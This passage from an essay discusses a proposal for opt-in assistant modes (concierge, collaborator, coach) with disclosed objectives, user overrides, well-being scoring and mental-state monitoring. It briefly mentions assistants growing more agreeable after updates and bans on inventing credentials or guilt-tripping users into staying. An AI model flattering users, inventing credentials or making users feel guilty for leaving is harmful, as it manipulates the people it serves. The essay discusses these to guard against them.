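The opt-in mode that Anderson and colleagues propose would borrow other practices from the professions besides a focus on long-term outcomes. Users would choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence. The user could always overrule it, change the goal or switch modes.

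The company would disclose what each mode is optimized for, such as engagement or later outcomes, so that auditors could compare the mode's behavior with its stated aim. It would also run the same tests after every major update to see whether the assistant had become more agreeable.

The easiest training signal to obtain would be a score for each reply, based on behavior that psychologists link to well-being. A reply might score well for helping the user tolerate uncertainty or for supporting them without endorsing everything they say. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would first have to check these scores against real outcomes. Fidelity codes for therapists need the same check, and their scores have predicted outcomes poorly.

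One objection is that any such mode imposes somebody's idea of a good life. Even when offered as coaching, disagreement can turn into pressure, and a company could use "well-being" to steer people toward values they don't share. Anderson and colleagues take this objection seriously, but reply that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and be able to turn it off. They say the aim is to make objectives visible, not to enforce one moral doctrine.

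This is a good answer for someone who can judge the coach's reasons. Choosing a coach is a more specific form of consent than accepting terms of use, and closer to the consent a therapist needs. The override is harder to get right, because a user may want to switch off the coach just when its advice is useful. Like the therapist at the elevator door, a coach could briefly remind the user once of what they agreed to, then comply.

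Choice protects people less if they never choose the mode. Anderson and colleagues don't ask companies to replace the ordinary default, so a user who prefers constant agreement could keep it. The professions also limit choice: a client can refuse treatment or change its goals, but can't give a therapist permission to exploit them. By the same reasoning, a ban on inventing credentials or making users feel guilty about leaving should apply in every mode, including the concierge.

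A role can also stop being suitable during a conversation. Someone might choose an AI collaborator to develop a business idea and, a week later, be sleeping three hours a night and certain that the idea will change the world. Anderson and colleagues want the assistant to watch for such patterns, slow down, say what it has noticed and ask whether the user wants a different mode. If things got worse, it would suggest outside help. To do this, the assistant would have to monitor the user's state of mind. That raises privacy concerns, and Illinois doesn't let licensed therapists use AI for such monitoring.

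Nobody has yet tested the whole proposal on users. Anderson and colleagues also concede that making the mode optional doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels influence what people choose. A button marked "challenge me" would probably attract different people from one marked "better for you," so they want audits to cover these design choices too.
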